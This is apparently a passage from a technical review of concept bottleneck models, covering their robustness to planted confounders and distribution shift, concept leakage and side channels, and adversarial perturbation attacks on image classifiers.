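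The X-ray concepts come from hospital reports. No comparable collection existed for skin lesions, so Yang and colleagues had the image-reading model GPT-4V describe 56,590 pictures. In both cases the concept predictors learn from images without the planted cue, an important difference from TravelingBirds, where the concept channels learned from the same misleading images as the rest of the model.

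### Reversing the link between patients and diagnoses

Yang and colleagues made ten two-class datasets, each with one planted confounder. In the training and validation images, all cases of one class come from one group of patients and all cases of the other class come from another. The test images reverse this pairing. In the hospital version of the skin-lesion task, for example, benign and malignant lesions come from different cities, Barcelona and Vienna, and the cities are swapped in the test images.

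Sex and age served as cues for both X-rays and skin-lesion images. The other X-ray cues were race, whether the patient was standing or lying down, and which of two public datasets the image came from. The other skin-lesion cues were skin colour and the part of the body. The classes are equally common, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that relied only on the planted cue would score 100% before the reversal and 0% after it.

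Another ten datasets have random splits and no planted cue. The table gives average accuracy in both settings, with arrows from accuracy before the reversal to accuracy after it.

| Model | X-rays, planted cue | Drop | X-rays, random split | Skin, planted cue | Drop | Skin, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ViT-L/14 | 96.7% → 17.0% | 79.7 | 70.2% | 95.6% → 47.6% | 48.0 | 84.3% |
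| Linear probe | 95.2% → 30.7% | 64.5 | 73.8% | 91.9% → 52.1% | 39.8 | 82.8% |
| Language-shaped learning | 86.9% → 55.1% | 31.8 | 67.0% | 88.9% → 59.1% | 29.8 | 77.2% |
| Post-hoc hybrid | 95.2% → 30.6% | 64.6 | 74.7% | 92.2% → 52.0% | 40.1 | 81.7% |
| LaBo | 93.5% → 34.8% | 58.7 | 72.1% | 89.9% → 51.4% | 38.4 | 80.0% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% → 58.8% | 30.9 | 73.1% | 86.0% → 71.9% | 14.1 | 78.1% |

(For KnoBo on reversed skin images, the published average is 70.5%, but the five published scores average 71.9%, which also agrees with the published drop.)

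KnoBo has the highest average accuracy after the reversal and the smallest average drop for both kinds of image. The planted cues strongly affected the fine-tuned network, a large vision transformer. When the cue was the X-ray's source dataset, the network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, so it had learned to recognise the source and almost nothing about the disease.

KnoBo itself scored only 52.3% after the same reversal, about as well as guessing, and it fell below 50% when the cue was the patient's age or position. It evidently still relies on the cue to some extent, possibly because of leakage or because sound medical concepts can themselves vary with age.

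The bottleneck also lowers performance on data without a planted cue. On randomly split X-rays, KnoBo scores 0.7 points below the linear probe, but on skin lesions it scores 4.7 points below the probe and 6.2 below the fine-tuned network. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss on skin lesions to weaker concept predictors, which were trained on less data.

### How much of the gain comes from the bottleneck

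In the study's main result, KnoBo's shifted accuracy is 32.4 points higher than the fine-tuned transformer's, averaged over X-rays and skin lesions. The two models differ in more than the bottleneck, because fine-tuning adapted all of the transformer's weights to the confounded images. The linear probe, a linear classifier on frozen features, is a closer match to KnoBo. KnoBo exceeds it by 28.1 points on reversed X-rays and 19.8 on reversed skin lesions.

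The language-shaped learning baseline helps separate the effect of concept knowledge from that of the bottleneck. It fine-tunes the backbone on the same concept data as KnoBo, then trains a linear classifier on the full features. On X-rays, it raised accuracy under shift from the probe's 30.7% to 55.1%, and KnoBo scored only 3.7 points higher. On skin lesions, it gained 7 points over the probe, and KnoBo scored 12.8 points higher still. Much of the benefit on X-rays therefore seems to come from concept training, which doesn't require a bottleneck. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning changed the backbone and left the baseline 6.1 points behind KnoBo on randomly split X-rays.

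Both measures are necessary because they can rank the same two models differently. When sex was the X-ray cue, KnoBo fell 10.0 points, from 88.6% to 78.6%, and language-shaped learning fell 9.7 points, from 84.0% to 74.3%. KnoBo was more accurate after the reversal but had the slightly larger drop. With race as the cue, KnoBo was again more accurate, at 79.0% against 76.4%, but dropped 5 points against 4.

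Two other concept models gained little or nothing. The post-hoc hybrid uses KnoBo's concepts, but its scores are almost identical to the linear probe's. Its second predictor lets it bypass the concepts, and the model uses the planted cue again. LaBo, whose concepts come from a language model, has no such bypass, but it selects its concepts separately for each dataset, using the confounded training images. It does only slightly better than the probe on X-rays and slightly worse on skin lesions.

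Good concept predictors seem to matter more than drawing the concepts from medical literature. Yang and colleagues score each model by its average accuracy over the confounded and random-split datasets. This score fell from 73.7% to 69.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin lesions when they replaced the trained concept predictors with direct comparisons between the image and the concept's text. It fell by less than one point on each image type when they asked the language model for concepts without giving it documents.

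Yang and colleagues also compared KnoBo with linear probes that used the same number of randomly selected features. KnoBo did better at every size, so using a small number of features is not enough to produce its results.

### When the concepts themselves shift

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) examines the stage that KnoBo depends on most and distinguishes two kinds of shift. Low-level shifts, such as noise or blur, should leave the concept values unchanged because the picture still shows the same objects. Concept-level shifts, such as moving a bird from water to land, change some concepts but should not change the predicted bird.

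A bottleneck can fail in three ways under these shifts:

- The concept predictor may respond to the noise and report different concepts for the same object.
- The concept values may be correct, but the class predictor may give weight to concepts, such as water, that no longer indicate the class.
- The concept list may lack what the model needs for a correct answer in the new setting, in which case no choice of class weights will help.

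Choi and colleagues tested three bottlenecks on frozen CLIP-type backbones: the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a model that learns unnamed concept directions from the data, and a model that uses concepts generated by GPT-3. They compared each with a linear probe on the same backbone.

The shifted data include CIFAR photographs with 15 kinds of corruption and two tasks with misleading backgrounds. In Waterbirds, the training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, and the test images completely reverse this. In Metashift, the training images show cats on sofas or beds and dogs near benches or bikes, and the test images show both animals on shelves. Camelyon17 is the only natural shift. Its training images of lymph-node tissue come from three hospitals, and its test images come from another hospital.

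The table gives accuracy, averaged over classes, before and after each shift. For the bottlenecks, the figure in brackets is accuracy on the shifted data after the adaptation Choi and colleagues propose. Zero-shot accuracy comes from comparing each shifted image with the class names, with no training on the task.

| Dataset | Zero-shot, shifted | Linear probe | Post-hoc | Unnamed concepts | GPT-3 concepts |
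|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 93.3 → 84.1% | 92.6 → 82.6% (84.4) | 96.3 → 89.8% (85.1) | 95.2 → 81.2% (84.6) |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9% | 66.7 → 55.3% | 66.0 → 51.5% (53.9) | 83.9 → 72.3% (70.8) | 68.4 → 52.2% (54.8) |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 97.4 → 54.1% | 97.8 → 32.0% (60.7) | 98.8 → 45.0% (61.1) | 98.8 → 46.2% (62.7) |
| Metashift | 94.7% | 97.3 → 80.4% | 97.9 → 84.5% (93.7) | 97.2 → 90.5% (93.8) | 98.0 → 83.7% (93.9) |
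| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 92.1 → 93.7% | 89.1 → 89.7% (91.2) | 97.0 → 95.0% (92.5) | 94.2 → 91.8% (93.2) |

Choi and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are not inherently more robust, and the table supports this. Without adaptation, a bottleneck is more accurate than the linear probe after the shift in 6 of the 15 comparisons, and its accuracy drops less in only 4. On Camelyon17, the bottleneck with unnamed concepts scored 95.0% at the new hospital and the probe 93.7%, even though the move lowered the bottleneck's accuracy by 2 points and raised the probe's by 1.6.

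In the two background tests, all three bottlenecks did worse than the probe on Waterbirds and better on Metashift. Choi and colleagues describe the losses under concept-level shift as particularly severe, which fits the Waterbirds results much better than the Metashift ones.

The concept list explains much of the post-hoc model's failure on Waterbirds. It covered nature, colours and textures but no parts of a bird, so the model could use little except the scenery. This is compatible with the TravelingBirds result, because the CBMs there had 112 bird attributes and no concept for the background.

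The good scores for unnamed concepts need some caution because the linear probe they are compared with may have been poorly trained. If so, its scores understate what the backbone can do without a bottleneck. Each of the three bottlenecks is two linear maps in a row, so a linear probe should be able to match it on ordinary images. But on CIFAR-100 the probe scored 17 points lower than the bottleneck with unnamed concepts and recognised its worst class only 4.3% of the time.

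### What adaptation restores

Choi and colleagues adapt a trained bottleneck to unlabelled images from the new setting, without using the original training data. They first give each image a provisional label from either the linear probe or the zero-shot classifier, whichever is more confident. They then address the three failures one at a time.

To repair the concept predictor, it adjusts the concept directions until the shifted images produce familiar concept values. The distance between an image's concept values v and the typical values for class y is

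D(v, y) = (v − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (v − μ_y),

where μ_y is the average and Σ_y the covariance of the concept values for that class in the original data. The method lowers the distance to the image's provisional class relative to the average distance to the other classes. A penalty keeps the new concept directions close to the old ones.

Next, the method retrains the class weights on the provisional labels. It then adds a few new concept directions (five in the main experiments) to cover concepts missing from the list.

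Which of these steps matters depends on the shift. Adjusting the concept directions produced most of the improvement on corrupted images and at the new hospital, where it worked better alone than with the other steps. It had almost no effect when backgrounds were misleading; there, retraining the class weights alone worked about as well as the full method. These results fit the distinction between a faulty concept predictor and a faulty class predictor.

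Adaptation raised accuracy on the shifted data in 12 of the 15 cases, by as much as 28.7 points for the post-hoc model on Waterbirds. It lowered accuracy in the other three. All three used unnamed concepts, and in each the bottleneck was already more accurate than the classifiers that supplied the provisional labels. Adapted models tend to end up about as accurate as those classifiers. On Metashift they reached about 94%, while the zero-shot classifier scored 94.7% with no bottleneck and no adaptation.

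The adapted concepts for Waterbirds are also a mixed success. Three of the five new directions corresponded to feathers, wings and beaks, which a robust model should use. But land-related concepts began to count in favour of "waterbird". This suits test images in which every waterbird stands on land, but the model has partly replaced one spurious cue with its opposite, and it could fail again on images of waterbirds on water.

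### Work on shifted images in 2026

Later experiments give more direct evidence that the choice of concepts matters. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) compares concept lists on Waterbirds for a linear CBM and a new variant. Retraining with only bird-related concepts raised accuracy in the two hardest groups by about 13 points each for the linear model, and by 10.1 and 6.4 points for the variant. Retraining with only background concepts lowered accuracy in those groups by 7.5 to 11.7 points, but largely preserved it in the groups most common in the training data.

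Deleting the background concepts from a trained model raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 39.7 points in the new variant, but accuracy on waterbirds collapsed. A model that has learned to recognise waterbirds largely by the water needs retraining before it can recognise them by the features of the bird. These comparisons change the concepts but not the type of model, so they do not measure the effect of the bottleneck itself.

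*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how much the predicted concepts change when an image is corrupted. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of concepts predicted for both the clean and corrupted images divided by the number predicted for at least one of them. If a clean image and its blurred copy each activate ten concepts and share eight, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

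On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the similarity fell quickly for an ordinary CBM with automatically chosen concepts. For a version that represents concepts in a curved space, it stayed above 0.7 even under the strongest corruption, about 0.35 higher than for the ordinary CBM. The ordinary CBM's drop is consistent with the first failure that Choi and colleagues describe. However, stable concepts are not necessarily accurate, since a model that reported the same concepts for every image would be perfectly stable.

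*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports higher accuracy on unseen types of image across many backbones. Its method uses text to guide how image features are compressed, and it appears to work better for changes of background than for changes of style. The result supports the idea that compression can filter out harmful variation, but a bottleneck guided by text doesn't necessarily have a nameable concept in each channel.

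In Zhang and colleagues' matched comparison, the concept-based classifier was less stable than the standard one under artificially generated disturbances. Natural shifts are harder to study this way because very few real-world datasets have concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortage with synthetic benchmarks that let researchers vary the choice of concepts and the quality of the annotations separately. Researchers could do the same with TravelingBirds by adding errors to its concept labels or giving similar backgrounds to species that share an attribute.

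## When the concept channels carry more than the concepts

Suppose two bird species have identical concept labels, including black wings. A class predictor that received only the true concepts could do no better than guess between them. But a trained concept predictor outputs a number rather than a yes or no. On the training photographs it gives "black wing" a value of 0.81 for the first species and 0.89 for the second, perhaps because the second usually stands in front of water and water raises the value slightly. A class predictor with a boundary at 0.85 then classifies all of these photographs correctly.

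This effect, called leakage, raises ordinary accuracy from 50% to 100%. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal it, because both values round to 1. If the two species swap backgrounds, their values swap too, and the class predictor gets every bird wrong while the concept predictions remain perfect. If the values were rounded to 0 or 1, the class predictor would score 50% with or without the swap.

The example contradicts the argument that a bottleneck filters its input. Koh and colleagues expected a black-wing channel to ignore the background because it learns from species with different backgrounds. This variety should put the value on the correct side of 0.5, but the concept labels only weakly constrain small differences above 0.5. Joint training can widen these differences because the class loss also adjusts the concept predictor. In sequential training, the class predictor can use any existing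 differences. In independent training, it learns from labels that are exactly 0 or 1, so it has no examples from which to learn a boundary at 0.85.

### Why ordinary training permits leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective. Let Zⱼ be the value of channel j, Cⱼ its concept and X the image. Concept training increases the mutual information I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ), which measures how much the channel reveals about its concept, but does not limit I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information the channel carries about the image beyond the concept. A channel could even encode the whole image and still meet the objective.

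Their remedy, the Minimal CBM, adds a penalty for this surplus. Training minimises

L_class + β Σⱼ L_concept,ⱼ + γ Σⱼ D_KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) ).

The last term compares the distribution of the channel's value given the image with one that depends only on the concept label. For yes-or-no concepts, it reduces to the squared distance between the channel's raw value and a fixed target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every channel.

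Before conversion to probabilities, 0.81 and 0.89 are 1.45 and 2.09. With the noise added, the best boundary between them identifies the species only about 63% of the time. But leakage adds up across channels. If all 112 channels of a bird model had the same gap and independent noise, a class predictor could combine them and be right more than 99.9% of the time. The penalty therefore has to close the gap by pulling both values towards 3.

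The fixed targets also give interventions a clear meaning. In an ordinary CBM, a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite raw value, so Koh and colleagues set a channel to the 95th percentile of its values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues report that Minimal CBMs are easier to interpret and respond better to interventions than the alternatives they tested.

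However, the penalty does not correct a channel that detects its concept from the wrong cue, such as using water to detect black wings, if that cue always matches the labels in training.

### What concept predictors respond to

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether concept predictors ignore the parts of an image that are irrelevant to the concept. The first tests used drawings in which up to eight positions each hold a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so a predictor gains nothing by looking at the wrong position. All the trained networks had perfect accuracy, but an adversarial search that changed only irrelevant pixels moved the concept values by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. The main version of this search set no limit on the size of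 the changes, so the figures describe a worst case.

In photographs, they blacked out either the part a concept refers to or an unrelated part. On CUB, hiding the relevant part changed an ordinary CBM's concept values by 0.113, and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. Hiding a bird's tail often left the predicted tail colour unchanged, evidently because the model inferred it from the head or body.

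Raman and colleagues see some promise in newer designs such as the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector. Its concept values moved by only 0.035 and 0.034 on CUB, but a tail channel that doesn't respond to the wing is no better grounded if it doesn't respond to the tail either. On the drawings, the CEM responded almost as strongly to the wrong shape (0.355) as to the right one (0.380), while the ordinary CBM separated them clearly (0.052 and 0.500).

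Training on more combinations of concepts did help, reducing how much a concept's value varied between images with the same label for that concept. This is consistent with the paper's proof that a predictor can reach low error on a concept from other concepts alone if enough of them correlate with it.

### How much species information the concepts contain

If the class prediction really came from the concepts, classifiers given the true concept labels should reach similar accuracy. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* tests this by training classifiers on the original labels for each photograph. The best reached 37.5% across the 200 species, while CBMs commonly exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the labels are noisy and record only yes or no, and a model may legitimately use details of a wing that its label omits.

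Most CBMs train on the majority concept labels for each species, which match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A concept predictor that scores 95% on the species-level labels must often predict attributes that the annotator did not see in the picture, which it can do by recognising the species.

To locate the extra information, the audit fits new linear classifiers to the concept values of trained models, first unrounded and then rounded to 0 or 1.

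| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From concept values | From rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, joint | per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, joint | per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

When concept labels are assigned per species, rounding the concept values to yes or no lowers the CBM's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Rounding removes differences such as that between 0.81 and 0.89, but the pattern of yes and no answers already identifies the species. Rounding is therefore little help against leakage here, although it is often proposed for that purpose. When each photograph has its own concept labels, rounding lowers accuracy by 5.1 points for the CBM and 13.5 for the CEM. The CEM's accuracy is also well above what its concept values support, because its class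 predictor uses the vectors behind those values.

Much of the species information seems to come from outside the relevant part of the bird. Species accuracy was 72.1% using concept values from a ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture. It was 42.8%, 32.0% and 15.9% using values from networks that computed each concept from a single patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels across. Part of this drop reflects worse concept detection, since concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%, 84.0% and 76.2%. Adding the class loss to the 33-pixel network raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, which is more direct evidence of leakage.

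Even with small patches, the network did not always use the right one. When it was trained on species labels, the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The species determines every label, so the network can predict body concepts by identifying the species from the head. Training on labels for each photograph instead gave 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

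A wing channel that relies on the bird's head has a different weakness from one that relies on the background. The head moves with the bird, so the first channel could still work when the background changes. It would fail on a bird whose head is hidden, or on a species that combines a familiar head with different wings.

### Accurate classes from wrong concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, look at the concepts that a model uses for each image and count how many are actually present. Their score is the harmonic mean

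Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

S is sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image. P is precision, the share of active concepts that the image's labels confirm, and A is class accuracy. Their harmonic mean is low if any one of them is low, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts.

They compared concept values taken directly from CLIP with values from a predictor trained on CUB's 312 attributes. In both cases, the model then selected which concepts to keep active for each image. The table gives the results for two selection methods on the larger CLIP backbone.

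| Concept values | Concepts active | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, looser selection | 16.3% | 83.2% | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP, stricter selection | 4.4% | 76.4% | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor, looser selection | 15.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor, stricter selection | 3.4% | 77.5% | 53.8% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model used about 51 concepts per image, of which about 8 (16%) were right. Two example birds had 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so concepts chosen at random for them would be right 9 or 10% of the time. CLIP's concept values were hardly better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.565. The named attributes therefore cannot explain the model's 83.2% accuracy.

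A more precise model is not always less accurate. Under the stricter selection, the trained predictor had almost three times the precision of CLIP and slightly higher accuracy. But stricter selection raised precision and lowered accuracy for both kinds of concept values, and the most precise model in the table was 5.7 points less accurate than the most accurate one.

Panousis and Marcos treat low precision as a sign of leakage. This sign is imperfect because precision counts a correct concept as wrong whenever the annotator missed it. Their measurements also come from ordinary test images, so they don't show whether the more precise models are more robust to distribution shift.

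### Why correcting concepts can fail on shifted images

Many newer models let information past the concepts deliberately, because an incomplete concept list limits accuracy. The extra route is called a side channel. The post-hoc hybrid of Yuksekgonul and colleagues has one, and a CEM builds one into every concept. For concept i, it computes two vectors from the image, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent", and passes on the mixture

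ĉᵢ = pᵢ cᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) cᵢ⁻,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept. When a user marks the concept as present, pᵢ becomes 1 and the class predictor receives cᵢ⁺. But cᵢ⁺ comes from the image too, so any trace of noise or background in it remains.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that this extra information can make corrections much less effective on shifted images. They added random noise to CUB photographs and corrected every concept in a CEM. The model was still much less accurate on the noisy photographs than on clean ones with the same corrections, and its vectors for the two sets still formed separate groups. They call this leakage poisoning. An ordinary CBM was equally accurate on both sets after the same corrections, because each correction sets a channel to the same constant regardless of the image.

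After the two species with black wings swap backgrounds, the ordinary CBM gets every bird wrong. Correcting the concept gives both species the same value, so accuracy rises to 50%, the highest possible from the concepts alone. A CEM whose vectors also encode the background could stay at 0% after the same correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard that such a CEM would fail. On any test distribution, a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only the corrected concepts.

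Their own model, MixCEM, tries to meet this standard by reducing the side channel's influence when the concept predictor is uncertain. It replaces each of the two vectors with

cᵢ = c̄ᵢ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) rᵢ(x).

Here c̄ᵢ is a learned vector shared by all images, and rᵢ(x) is a residual computed from the image. H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the prediction in bits, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even split. At a probability of 0.95 the residual keeps 71% of its strength, and at 0.6 it keeps 3%. After training, a calibration step adjusts the probabilities to reflect the model's actual uncertainty.

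The design relies on the observation that concept predictions were much less certain for noisy bird images than for clean photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM was more accurate than strong competing models on both ordinary and shifted images, with and without corrections. The design is weak when a shift leaves the concept predictor confident, because the residual would then pass through almost in full. This may happen with a sharp photograph of a bird in front of the wrong but familiar background.

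### Measuring reliance on a side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how often the side channel changes the model's prediction. They run the model once normally and once with the side channel's output replaced by its average over the training images. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which both runs predict the same class. If 600 of 1,000 test images get the same prediction in both runs, the score is 60%. Their formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points for 1,000 images, although they give 2 in their worked example.

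Models trained only for accuracy had low scores even on a task where the concepts were enough, adding two handwritten digits with the digits as concepts. Simple class predictors partly used the side channel to make up for their limits. For instance, a linear predictor can't compute "exactly one of these two concepts is present" unless the side channel supplies the combination.

Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for disagreement between the two runs. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, a model with a linear class predictor scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty shifted most of the predictor's weight from the side channel to named attributes such as grey hair. It also made models respond more strongly to corrected concepts.

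SIS does not detect leakage inside the concept values. An ordinary CBM has no side channel, so it automatically scores 100%, even if it tells two species apart by whether a concept value is 0.81 or 0.89. A full check also has to test the concept values.

### The case for allowing some leakage

A strict bottleneck loses any useful feature that its concept list omits. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on leakage poisoning, defends some leakage on these grounds in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, set out his argument and test it. Leakage is benign, on this view, if the model stays accurate and corrections still work. He proposes two conditions, written here for true concepts C, predicted concepts Ĉ, a side channel Z and the class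 Y:

- Sufficiency, I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), means that the side channel holds everything the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts.
- Localisation, I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ), means that what a concept adds to the other concepts stays in its own channel. C₋ᵢ stands for all concepts except i.

For the two species with black wings, a model that met both conditions would keep the difference between them in the side channel and use the wing channel only for the wing. A user could then correct the wing channel without erasing that difference. But the conditions don't distinguish bill shape from background. Either counts as information about the class if it predicts the class in the training data, so a model whose leakage is benign for corrections may still fail under a distribution shift.

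Verghese and colleagues also prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. To see how a correction can do harm, suppose the concept predictor is wrong on 10% of images, the side channel flags those images, and the class predictor has learned to reverse the concept whenever the flag is on. The model is then always right. If a user corrects the concept on those images but the flag stays on, the class predictor reverses the correct value, and accuracy falls to 90%.

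They measured such harm on CUB in models with side channels, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average class loss by 0.0198. Training the models to do well with every concept corrected, as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, turned this into a decrease of 0.0019. Even then, 91.2% of the orders included at least one stage that was worse than no correction. Adding a penalty on each correction that increases the loss reduced this share to 51.4% and the average worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

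Accuracy stayed near 78% throughout, so a model can keep a side channel and still respond to corrections much better than it would by default. The harm was greater when the concept list left more of the class unexplained, which is also when a side channel is most useful. These tests used ordinary photographs, and the side channel may behave differently under distribution shift.

### Robustness results without a leakage measurement

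If a CBM beats a standard network on shifted images but nobody has measured its leakage, the result cannot be credited to the concepts. The channels may have carried some other cue that survived the shift. A poor result is equally ambiguous, because the concepts may have been sound while a leaked cue caused the class predictor's errors.

How a model was trained can rule out some explanations. On TravelingBirds, the independently trained CBM did as well as the joint one, although the independent model's class predictor had learned only from exact zeros and ones. Small differences between concept values are therefore unlikely to explain the advantage over the standard model, but species information in the pattern of yes and no answers still could. KnoBo's class predictor, by contrast, learned from concept probabilities on images with the planted cue, so it could have used traces of the hospital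 or patient group in those probabilities.

Researchers could test this with little extra work by refitting the class predictor on rounded concept values, switching off any side channel, and comparing accuracy before and after the shift. If accuracy on the shifted images rises, the leaked information included a cue that failed on them. If it falls, the model was relying on something useful that its concept list lacks.

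## Adversarial attacks on concept bottleneck models

Two studies of attacks on CBMs seem to conflict. Sinha and colleagues found that the predicted concepts are easy to change (*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*). But Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) found that CBMs predict classes more accurately under attack than standard networks do (*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*).

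Both teams used CUB and Concept MNIST (handwritten digits with added concept labels) and assumed that the attacker knows all the model's weights. But their perturbations probably differed greatly in size.

### Changing the concepts but not the class

Sinha and colleagues search for a perturbation that changes the concept values as much as possible without changing the predicted class or altering any pixel by more than ε. An erasure attack pushes a detected concept below the threshold for "present", an introduction attack pushes absent concepts above it, and a confounding attack does both at once. Each step computes the gradient of a loss that combines the targeted concept values with the score of the original class, then moves every pixel by 0.0001 in the direction given by the gradient.

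They drew 500 test images from each dataset and skipped any where the model got the class or at least 40% of the concepts wrong. The digit dataset has 12 concepts, ten of which name the digit. The third dataset contains knee x-rays with ten graded concepts, and a concept counts as erased if its value moves by more than 2.

The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the attack erased. For the birds, it also gives the Jaccard similarity between the concepts predicted before and after a confounding attack, and the error on unaltered photographs.

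| Training | Erased, digits | Erased, birds | Erased, x-rays | Similarity, birds | Class error, birds | Concept error, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 0.20 | 19% | 13% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 0.23 | 24% | 7% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% | 0.25 | 21% | 11% |
| Joint with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% | 0.49 | 27% | 19% |
| Hybrid with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% | 0.54 | 28% | 18% |

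Hybrid training fits only the concept predictor for the first half of training, then the whole model. Without the defence, the attack erased more than half of the targeted concepts in almost every case. An attack on the joint model that ignored the concepts erased only 1% of them on bird images, so a standard test would have missed most of this weakness. Introduction attacks on bird images added new concepts equal to about a third of the original set, or six or seven false concepts for a bird with 20 predicted ones.

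Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, because the class loss can tie them to spurious cues. Most of their results support this, but the confounding attack on x-rays moved the sequential model's concept values by an average of 1.06 and the joint model's by only 0.57. Their joint model also learned the bird concepts poorly, with a concept error of 13%, against 3.1% for the joint model of Koh and colleagues. Sinha and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.001, a tenth of the weight that Rasheed and colleagues used on the same dataset. Some of the joint model's instability may come from channels that the concept labels hardly constrained.

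### What the concept defence costs

The defence, Robust Concept Learning, is a form of adversarial training. It repeatedly alters each training image to increase the concept error, then trains the model to predict the correct concepts from both the original and the altered image. When Sinha and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes from 0.2 to 0.5, erasure succeeded on 99% of bird concepts in the joint model and 36% in the defended hybrid.

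The defended models also did worse on unaltered bird images. The hybrid's class error rose from 21% to 28% and its concept error from 11% to 18%. An 18% error may be no better than marking every concept absent, and no attack could change the output of a predictor that always did that, so the lower attack success is only partly a gain. The defence looks better on the x-rays, where concept error fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.53, although error in the severity grade rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

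The size of the perturbations is unclear. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the limit of 0.2 for birds equals 51 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is often visible. The limits of 30 for digits and 10 for x-rays make sense only on a scale up to 255. The published step size also doesn't fit the reported results. An erasure attack with 1,000 steps of 0.0001 cannot change a pixel by more than 0.1, so raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 should have no effect. Yet the reported success rate on birds rose from 65% to 99%.

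Sinha and colleagues did not include a standard network, which has no named concepts to attack. Koh and colleagues' multitask model, which predicts concepts without a bottleneck, would be a suitable baseline. If an attacker could erase its concepts just as easily, the weakness would come from predicting concepts with a deep network rather than from the bottleneck.

### Higher class accuracy under weak attacks

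Rasheed and colleagues use a better matched baseline. Their standard network has the same layers as the CBMs, including the 112-channel layer, but trains on class labels alone. Narrowing therefore can't explain a difference between it and the CBMs, as with the standard model on TravelingBirds.

The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the class loss and brings the image back within ε of the original after each step. On the digits, once ε exceeded 0.1, the sequential CBM was 3.67 points more accurate than the standard network and 2.15 points more accurate than the joint CBM. On the birds, the standard network was more accurate on unaltered photographs and at ε from 0.0005 to 0.001. Above that, the sequential CBM was the most accurate, and at 0.005 it exceeded the standard network by 10.7 points and the joint CBM by 9.03.

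These are very small perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness levels. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. Robustness tests on small photographs commonly allow changes of up to eight levels.

The CBMs' advantage on the birds disappeared when Rasheed and colleagues trained all three models on attacked images. The standard network then outperformed the CBMs by about 9% and was also more robust at values of ε not used in training. It also did better on the birds under two other attacks, Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest class boundary. On the digits, these attacks gave mixed results. On the birds, CBMs did better only against PGD above a certain size and without adversarial training,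 although the paper's abstract describes them as more accurate and better defended against a range of attacks.

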